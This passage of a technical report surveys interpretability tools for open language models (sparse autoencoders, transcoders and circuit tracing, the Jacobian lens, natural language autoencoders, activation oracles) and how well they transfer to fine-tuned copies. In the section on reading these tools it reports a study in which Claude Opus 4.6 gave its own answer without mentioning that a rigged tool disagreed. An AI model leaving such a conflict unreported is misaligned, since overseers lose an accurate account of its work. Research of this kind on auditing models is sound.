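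Coverage is worst for the largest open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and lets people browse their latents, lists nothing for Kimi, GLM or gpt-oss-120b. Someone could have uploaded an SAE for one of these models elsewhere, but none of them has a suite comparable to those in the table. The other large models have only fragments:

- **Kimi.** Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire does not mention releasing it. Collecting the activations took ten machines with eight GPUs each about six hours.
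- **DeepSeek.** Goodfire published two SAEs for a single layer of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in 2025, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. In Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the company also supplies databases of the passages that most strongly activate each latent, since few independent researchers can run R1. For the newer *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, someone has released Jacobian lenses, which estimate how activations at one layer affect a later one. They were fitted on just 25 prompts and have no dictionary of latents.
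- **gpt-oss.** OpenAI released two models on 5 August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. An individual researcher, Andy Arditi, published SAEs for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, the following month.

A small company is unlikely to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model on its own hardware, so the lack of SAEs for models that large may matter less to it than the gaps among mid-sized models. Neuronpedia lists Qwen3.6-27B, for example, but no SAE release for it. A developer may have to choose between the newest base model and one with a full set of tools.

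### Community-trained SAEs

Individuals and small groups have filled some of the gaps, usually within months. David Chanin, a co-developer of a widely used SAE library, released SAEs for Gemma 4 in June 2026. The *gemma-loupe* release, by rhizomatous, provides an SAE with 49,152 latents for each of the 35 text layers of E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model.

The gemma-loupe documentation is better than that of some official releases. It gives the number of training tokens (one billion), their source (English web pages from the public RedPajama v2 collection) and the main settings, and it includes the 20 strongest examples for every latent. It also states that the SAEs do not cover the model's image and audio parts and may work less well in other languages. The latents have no labels, so a user would have to read the examples or pay to have a language model read them.

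Kruger's release, described in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, covers all 60 layers of Gemma-4-31B. It includes labels for only 50 of the 43,008 latents in each layer, or about one in 860. Claude and GPT-4o labelled each of these latents independently, and when Kruger tested the labels on new examples, only 35.8% passed. Many builders don't measure this pass rate, and a user should treat an untested label from any release as a guess. Kruger doesn't state in the post what text he trained on or how much of it he used.

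*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* shows why the training text matters. Its builder trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of programming material, about one-seventieth of what Google usually used. The suite still looks as complete as an official one, with an SAE of 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers. Code suited the builder's purpose, which was to select latents for training a smaller model that drafts code for Qwen3.8-27B to check, making generation faster.

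However, in the builder's own tests, the additional training on code raised the penalty for using the SAEs' reconstruction of the model's reasoning text from 8.5% to 16%. For that text, the builder recommends the earlier versions, which had trained on 50 million tokens. If the personnel-software company had fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, these SAEs would be the closest set available, but they may have no latent for taking an employee's side in a dispute. The SAE would still list 50 latents for every token, and nothing in that list would show that the relevant one was missing.

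The smallest releases cover one layer. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents that took about four hours to train on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The SAE was trained on the MLP output at layer 16, so it can't replace a residual-stream SAE. Kroonen AI trained a second SAE of the same design on a fine-tuned copy of the model to compare the two.

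Some SAE releases document what their SAEs can't do. *REINS SAE*, a set for two small Qwen3.5 models, reports low reconstruction error and almost no dead latents, but notes that neither result establishes what any latent means. *gemma4_e2b_gf1_behaviorSAE_topk_k16_L10_bnb4bit* advises against using its SAE to detect deception. The training prompts told the model to play a deceptive character, so the latents may reflect obedience to a role instead of the model's own deception.

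### Using a suite, step by step

If the company wants to know what its fine-tuned model represents when it answers workplace questions, the usual software is Decode Research's *SAELens*, a free Python library that downloads and runs sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from many builders. Installing it takes one command, and loading an SAE takes a few lines of code that name the release and the layer.

The company first has to choose an SAE. Qwen-Scope covers 32 layers at two sparsity levels, and the Qwen Team gives no simple rule for choosing among them. For tracing a behaviour in Gemma 3, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active on a typical token. SAEs with this middle level of sparsity are available at only four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Starting near the middle layers is a reasonable default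 for Qwen too.

Next, the company loads its fine-tuned model with Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for open models. It attaches a hook, a short function that copies the activations as they leave the chosen layer, and uses SAELens to encode the copies into latents. Decode Research explains that an SAE accepts activations from any source, as long as the vectors have the right length.

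Layer-numbering mistakes are easy to miss. The Qwen Team numbers the layers of its 27-billion-parameter model from 1 to 64, while SAELens numbers them from 0. Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the token vectors from before the first layer. Someone who is off by one will give the SAE activations from the neighbouring layer. Those vectors have the same length, so the code still runs and returns latents. A simple check is to measure the reconstruction error on ordinary text with the original model. A value far above the published figure suggests that the SAE is connected to the model incorrectly.

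The official instructions can also mislead users. Google DeepMind's page for its Gemma 3 4B SAEs gives a loading example for layer 12, but its technical paper places the SAEs in the example's folder at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The example is also written for a command that returns three results, while the current SAELens documentation shows the command returning one. Both problems would take an experienced engineer minutes to fix but might take a newcomer an afternoon.

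The company then has to rank the latents. With 400 prompts of 500 tokens each and 50 active latents per token, the SAE returns ten million non-zero values. Sorting them by size alone tends to bring up latents that are active on almost any text. The *Qwen-Scope* team describes a better method, which compares two groups of prompts. If half the prompts concern workplace disputes and the other half are unrelated, each latent j gets the score

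score_j = (average of f_j on workplace prompts) − (average of f_j on other prompts)

where f_j is the latent's value. A latent that responds to all text gets a score near zero, and one that responds to employment law gets a high score. The company can also discard the first token of each prompt, where activations are often extreme. In Gemma Scope 2 the problem is smaller, because Google DeepMind added a penalty during training that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

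A high score in this comparison shows only that a latent distinguishes workplace questions from other questions, and many latents would do that in the original model too. To learn what the fine-tuning changed, the company would also have to run the same prompts through the original model.

Finally, the company looks up the top 20 or so latents on Neuronpedia. Each latent has a page, called a dashboard, that shows the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active and, if someone has generated one, a label. Reading the passages takes longer than reading the label but is safer, because a latent labelled "workplace conflict" might respond to any formal complaint, including one about broadband.

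### Memory and hosted services

The model takes up most of the memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 9 billion weights needs 18 gigabytes, and one with 27 billion needs 54. An SAE has two large matrices, so it has about 2 × activation length × number of latents weights.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 GB | 54 GB |
| SAE for one layer | 1.1 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Model and one SAE | 19 GB | 56 GB |
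| SAEs for all layers, at one sparsity level | 34 GB | 107 GB |

The SAE memory figures double if the software loads the SAEs as four-byte numbers. The 9B model and one SAE should fit on a 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4090 if the prompts, which also use memory, are short. The 27B model needs an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU or several smaller ones. Compressing its weights to four bits each would reduce them to about 14 gigabytes, but would also make the activations slightly different from those the SAE was trained on.

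The company can save the activations from its 400 prompts to an ordinary disk and then load one SAE at a time, so it doesn't have to hold all the SAEs in memory at once. The activations take up about 1.6 gigabytes per layer, or 52 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

Developers can do some of the work on Neuronpedia without running a model locally. They can search more than 50 million latents and other directions by the meaning of their labels or by the text that activates them. For some models, they can also run prompts and strengthen or weaken a latent to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia's late 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, added these functions for Llama 3.3 70B, with up to four prompts of 256 tokens in each batch request. Running that model locally would take about 140 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone.

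For other releases, Neuronpedia has only the dashboards. During 2026, visitors could browse the latents in *Qwen-Scope* and Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, but they couldn't run their own text through the models. Users can ask Neuronpedia to enable live use, but this would not help the company much because the site runs the models in its catalogue, which doesn't include the company's fine-tuned copy.

The company therefore has to compute the latents itself, but it can look up what they mean on Neuronpedia. It can also download the site's public labels and examples and match them to its own results by latent number. These labels and examples come from the original model, so for any latent that matters, the company should also collect the passages that activate it most in the fine-tuned copy and compare them with Neuronpedia's examples.

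## How the circuit-tracing tools and text explainers work

An SAE gives the personnel-software company a list of latents for each token. The list might include "dismissal" and "taking the employee's side", but it doesn't show how one led to the other, or whether either affected the answer. Circuit-tracing tools map these influences one prompt at a time. Text explainers are language models that describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so the user doesn't have to look up latents.

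### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing an influence through a model. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, small units that each apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of changing one part of the input depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an SAE latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, and that tracing it through an MLP requires accounting for all of them.

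Their way round this was the transcoder. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict what an MLP writes to the residual stream from what the MLP reads. The loss therefore compares its output, ŷ, with the MLP's output instead of with its own input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

Each latent then represents a small step of computation. Its encoder direction determines when it activates, and its decoder direction is what it then adds to the residual stream.

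Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, put transcoders in place of every MLP in a model. Two nonlinear operations still lie between one latent and the next. Attention decides how much each token draws on earlier ones, and normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block. The method records the attention patterns and scaling factors for the prompt and then holds them fixed. After that, the only operations between two latents are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the influence of a source latent s on a target latent t is

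A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the value of the source latent. The weight w_(s→t) sums over every route from the source's decoder direction to the target's encoder direction, both straight along the residual stream and through attention to another token. The target's total input is the sum of the influences that reach it, and the target is active if that sum exceeds its threshold.

Transcoders copy MLPs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest set on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. When the transcoders replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of prompts. To close this gap, the method adds back the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's output on the prompt, as a fixed vector. These differences appear in the attribution graph as error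 nodes.

In this example with invented numbers, a latent promoting the answer "Austin" has a threshold of 1.5. A "Texas" latent with value 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, a "capital city" latent with value 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.0, and an error node contributes −0.1. The total is 2.1, so the "Austin" latent is active. Without the "Texas" latent, the total would be 0.9 and the "Austin" latent would be inactive.

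Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so the graph can't explain where their contents came from. If a developer traces a fine-tuned copy using transcoders trained on the base model, anything the transcoders miss about the changed MLPs ends up in the error nodes, and the corrected model still reproduces the copy's output exactly. A matching output therefore doesn't show that the transcoders fit the copy. The share of influence on the answer that comes from error nodes is a better sign.

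### From a full graph to a readable one

A full attribution graph has a node for each active latent, each prompt token, each error and each likely output token. Ameisen and colleagues found around a hundred active latents per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The software works through nodes one at a time, using a backward pass (the operation that computes gradients in training) to find the connections into each. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses this method, traces only the 7,500 most influential latents because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

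The software then prunes the graph. It estimates each node's total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes, and keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. Among their connections, it keeps those that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues call the 80% and 98% thresholds arbitrary.

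Next, a person groups latents that do the same job. In one test, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this labour.

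Because attention is held fixed, the graph includes information that attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. The research group OpenMOSS has since added latents for attention. Neuronpedia can generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

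### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, and researchers test it by changing latents and watching the output. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the graph contained a "Texas" latent that became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggests that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. But the model could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, with "Texas" active as a by-product.

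To test whether the "Texas" latent affected the answer, the researchers suppressed it and substituted one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been a by-product, the swap should not have changed the answer. Šekrst and Geld note that the test is partly independent of the transcoder because the original model produced the answer. However, the latents that the researchers changed came from the transcoder.

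Other checks have only partly confirmed the predictions. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 used one set of latents for the final digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed the final digit and left the approximate size intact, which supports the separation between the two.

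### The released library

Anthropic released the method as free software in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia. Two weeks later, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site. A user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. At first this worked only for Gemma 2 2B, with transcoders from Gemma Scope.

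The library, *circuit-tracer*, now covers five model families. Some of its transcoders are cross-layer, a more expensive kind that spans several layers at once.

| Model | Transcoders available |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Single-layer |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, pretrained and instruction-tuned | Single-layer |
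| gpt-oss-20b | Cross-layer |

The list doesn't include Qwen3.5, and Qwen-Scope contains only residual-stream SAEs. The personnel-software company would therefore have to train transcoders before it could use this library to trace circuits in its own model. If it had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B instead, it could have started with existing transcoders, but it would still have needed to check how well they fit its fine-tuned model.

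The smallest models need only modest hardware. Gemma 2 2B runs on a 15-gigabyte GPU, the kind that Google's Colab notebook service provides for free. Qwen3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the transcoders need additional memory. Gemma 3 needs an alternative mode that the documentation describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

Generating a graph takes one command or a few lines of Python, but the usual installation command downloads another developer's separate copy of the project. A company that wants the original can get it from Decode Research's repository.

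### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

A model may build up a single concept over several layers. Single-layer transcoders then represent the concept with a separate latent at each layer, and the graph fills with long chains of near-duplicates. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a^ℓ′ stands for the latents that read at layer ℓ′, the reconstruction at layer ℓ is

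ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over every layer ℓ′ up to ℓ

One latent can therefore replace a whole chain, which makes the graph shorter. But every pair of layers needs its own decoder, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, needs 903 decoders instead of 42.

Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two open models. The last column assumes that an Nvidia H100 GPU costs $3 per hour.

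| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |

The larger transcoder would have about 400 billion weights, over 40 times as many as the model it explains. Single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents would need about an eleventh of the compute, which would cost roughly $1,000. Ameisen and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to cross-layer transcoders because they need far fewer latents to perform equally well. At equal training cost, they found cross-layer transcoders better on some measures and comparable on others.

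Google DeepMind reduced the arithmetic with specialised code that skips inactive latents, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Even so, Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. Free software for training cross-layer transcoders, such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), saves programming work, but the developer must still pay for the compute.

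A shorter graph can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes experiments on a toy model whose computation the researchers knew. Cross-layer transcoders sometimes represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the Dallas example, this could connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and hide the step through Texas. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it gives small developers a reason not to assume that the expensive version is better.

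### Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons

Developers may not need transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had generally considered this impractical because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which seemed likely to make circuits of neurons too large to understand.

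Arora and colleagues made circuits about 100 times smaller by measuring an MLP's neurons before its final matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had measured the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream after that mixing. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons by a different method, which holds nonlinear operations fixed much as circuit tracing does. This method needs one backward pass, while the usual one needed ten in their setup.

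Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and must prefer "have" to "has". If m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

The researchers switched a neuron off by setting it to its average value. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full model's preference on its own. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 1, and switching off those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. The circuits were about as small as those built from Llama Scope's SAE latents. Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about a city, its state and the state's capital on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons that carried out the step from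 city to state, and could change the answer by adjusting them.

A major advantage for someone with a fine-tuned model is that this approach uses the model's own neurons, so they don't need a dictionary trained on another model, which might not fit. It removes the need to train transcoders, but someone still has to find out what each neuron does. The evidence comes mostly from grammar, where the right answer is clear and examples are easy to generate. A tendency to side with employees may not be explained by just 200 neurons. The researchers wrote their rules for the operations in Llama 3, so a model with a different architecture may need new ones.

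### The Jacobian Lens

The Jacobian Lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates an activation into a ranked list of words. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page demonstrates it by asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps. At a layer inside the model, the lens ranks "spiders" first, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

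A model turns its final-layer activation into scores for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix, W_U. That matrix doesn't suit activations from earlier layers, which later layers still have to process. The lens therefore first estimates what an earlier activation h_ℓ will contribute to the final layer. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formula as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

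J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a slight change in each number at layer ℓ changes each number in the final activation. Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average over many prompts. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, explains that a matrix from a single prompt would reflect that prompt's peculiarities.

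Fitting the lens means running prompts through the model and averaging the results. Unlike training an SAE, it doesn't involve adjusting weights to reduce a loss. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens, and the released lenses use 1,000. By that standard, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash lenses, fitted on 25 prompts, are rough. Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

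The personnel-software company could fit a lens to its own fine-tuned copy instead of borrowing one. The matrices for all 32 layers would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. The lens's output would be easy to read but limited to single tokens. "Unfair" might appear near the top for a question about a dismissal, but no single token stands for "assumes the employer is at fault". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to an older technique and says it shows what a model represents, not how the model computes it.

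### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can produce whole descriptions instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation h. Training reduces the error

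‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Training therefore rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They now begin with a warm start, in which Claude summarises many passages of text and both parts learn to match the summaries to activations. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to that starting style. Reconstruction quality is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The score is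 typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected the output, although some of the altered lines were odd.

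Anthropic released its training code and a set of trained NLAs for open models. A comment in the Hacker News discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists four models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in a Neuronpedia post also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders*, say that anyone can try the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B through the site. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Andy Xu, an independent contributor, trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it workable for simple concepts but could not reproduce the rhyme planning with it.

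None of these covers Qwen3.5-9B, so the company would have to train its own NLA. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 an hour, excluding the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a full recipe for Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to the company's model, and have released their code. Their warm start used 500,000 target descriptions from Claude, one for each of five positions in 100,000 documents, and a developer copying it would have to pay for these too. Their reinforcement learning ran for 500 rounds, but most of the improvement on their tests came in the first 100, so a much shorter run might be enough.

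NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and the company's 400 test prompts contain 500 tokens each, so describing every token would mean generating 100 million tokens. Describing ten tokens from each prompt would take only two million. Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. With groups of 16, the company would need 12,500 descriptions instead of 200,000. This works well if the information extends over a whole passage, but averaging can lose information that appears at only one token.

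### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is also a language model that receives activations, but it answers questions about them. The company could ask the oracle whether the model assumes that the employer is at fault, instead of reading NLA explanations until one mentions the subject.

Training an oracle requires examples with known answers. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks the assistant for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues, who coined the name, found that oracles do better if they first learn a simpler task, such as reconstructing the text around an activation. The method's main limitation is that researchers can train an oracle only on facts they can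 establish some other way, so they have to hope it will generalise to questions about a model's hidden tendencies.

Oracles are cheaper to train than NLAs because they need neither a reconstructor nor reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared oracles built on top of an NLA with oracles that had first learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation. The second kind was often competitive and took less compute. In their tests, rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% in either direction. A question also gives the oracle a hint it can use to make up a plausible answer. If the company asked about blame, it would probably get an answer about blame, whether or not the activation contained anything about it.

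### Reading latents, graphs and sentences

These tools differ in how much the user has to know. To read a list of latents, the user has to compare labels with example passages and recognise when a label is wrong. Lin describes a latent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers" using an older method. In every example, the token after the strongest activation was "8", so the latent represented a prediction that 8 would come next. A personnel manager could learn to catch mistakes like this, but would first need to know that some latents represent the text so far and others represent predictions about the text to come.

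Using an attribution graph takes much more skill. The graph usually explains the choice of one token in one response, so the user must first turn a broad concern into a narrow question, such as why the model wrote "unfair" at a certain point. The user then groups the latents, follows the main paths and designs an intervention to test them. Šekrst and Geld say that the Dallas graph took a great deal of human effort, which must be repeated for each prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and generated the graphs automatically, but still relied on human experts to work out the final circuits.

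Anyone can read an NLA's descriptions, but they may be false, and judging them takes experience. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, give little weight to isolated details, and confirm important findings with another method. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The personnel manager could have read the descriptions, but making the graph would have required a specialist and a set of transcoders for the model.

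## Tests of released tools on fine-tuned copies

Builders fit each released tool to one model's activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those activations, so the personnel-software company would be running its SAE or text explainer on a slightly different model from the one the builder used. Researchers have tested how much this matters, most often by checking how well a base model's SAE reconstructs a fine-tuned copy's activations.

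The tests mainly report two measures, unexplained variance and added loss. Unexplained variance is 1 minus explained variance. Added loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and run the later layers on those. Unexplained variance can be noticeable even when added loss is small, because the SAE may lose a part of the activation that has little influence on the next token.

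### Base-model SAEs on chat models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them. On the chat model, the base model's SAE added 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. It left 39% of the variance in activations unexplained, compared with 31%. These figures exclude a few tokens with extremely large activations, mostly line breaks and the first token of a text, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. The swap failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, an older Google model whose chat version has weights unusually far from those of its base model.

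Lieberum and colleagues found a similar split with Gemma 2 9B. They ran SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the chat version on 1,024 responses that the chat version wrote. The base model's SAEs added only slightly more loss than the chat version's, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and also adds some new chat features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base-model SAE would miss the new features, but missing them would barely increase the added loss.

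He and colleagues ran the test that covers the most layers, using 64 Llama Scope SAEs, two per layer, on 4,000 chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Performance got clearly worse only at the last layer. At layer 15, the wider SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the instruction-tuned model's. They think this is because predicting chat text is more robust to the SAE's errors, so they do not conclude that the SAE fits the instruction-tuned model better. They also had no SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model for comparison, which makes their result harder to interpret than the swaps on Mistral and Gemma.

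Wang and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked text. The base-model SAEs worked about as well as the instruction-tuned ones at all six layers tested except the deepest, so a developer borrowing an SAE should avoid that layer.

Instruction tuning usually involves far more data than the company's few hundred examples, so these results are encouraging. But they concern broad training, and the company trained its model on one subject.

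### Narrow training

Reinforcement learning on a single kind of problem is closer to the company's case. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, trained an SAE on web text at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then trained the model to solve mathematics or programming problems. They ran the same text through the model before and after this training, so any difference came from the weights. The cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940 for mathematics, and from 0.952 to between 0.945 and 0.949 for code. Of the 1,000 latents most often active in the base model, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 after training.

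Zhao and colleagues describe the fall in similarity as modest, but it looks larger when measured by what the SAE missed. If the cosine is c, the share of the activation's squared length that lies outside the reconstruction's direction is 1 − c². That share rose from about 8% to 13% in the worst case, an increase of more than half. The top 1,000 latents are only 1.5% of the SAE's 65,536, and because they are the most common, a new or rare concept is least likely to appear among them. The training method also used this same SAE to decide which tokens to reward, which may have kept the model closer to the SAE's dictionary than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

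*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to copies of instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B that were fine-tuned separately on four tasks. Its rationale is that the SAE stays fixed, so any change in its latents reflects a real change in the model. This is true when the latents are compared on the same text, but the model can also change in a direction that no latent represents, as in the earlier toy example.

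### Concepts missing from the dictionary

The main limit of the evidence on SAEs is that good average reconstruction shows only that the dictionary still covers most of what the copy represents. A concept created by fine-tuning may have no latent, and that concept may be what the auditor is looking for.

An average can easily hide the problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fine-tuning adds a component that accounts for a tenth of the variance on the one token in a hundred where the model is assigning blame for a dismissal. If the SAE misses this component entirely, its average unexplained variance rises by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The gap between the two Mistral SAEs on the chat model was about 80 times as large, and Kissane and colleagues still considered the transfer surprisingly good.

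How much this matters depends on whether fine-tuning creates new concepts or only changes how the model uses old ones. Web text contains plenty of arguments about unfair dismissal, so Qwen3.5-9B-Base probably already represents taking an employee's side. If the company's training only made that concept active more often, a released SAE could show the change. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) notes earlier reports of concepts with no direction in the base model, but the paper is about flaws in the method behind such reports. The tests on chat models and reinforcement learning can't settle the question because they mostly measure averages.

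The company can do a partial check by running the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned copy, computing the SAE's error on each token, and reading the passages where the error rose most in the copy. Those passages would show where to look for the missing concept, though they wouldn't identify it.

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned copy may not help either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

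### Pruned and compressed copies

Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which also changes the weights. One compression method, pruning, sets some of them to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also factors in the usual size of each weight's input, and SparseGPT is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original.

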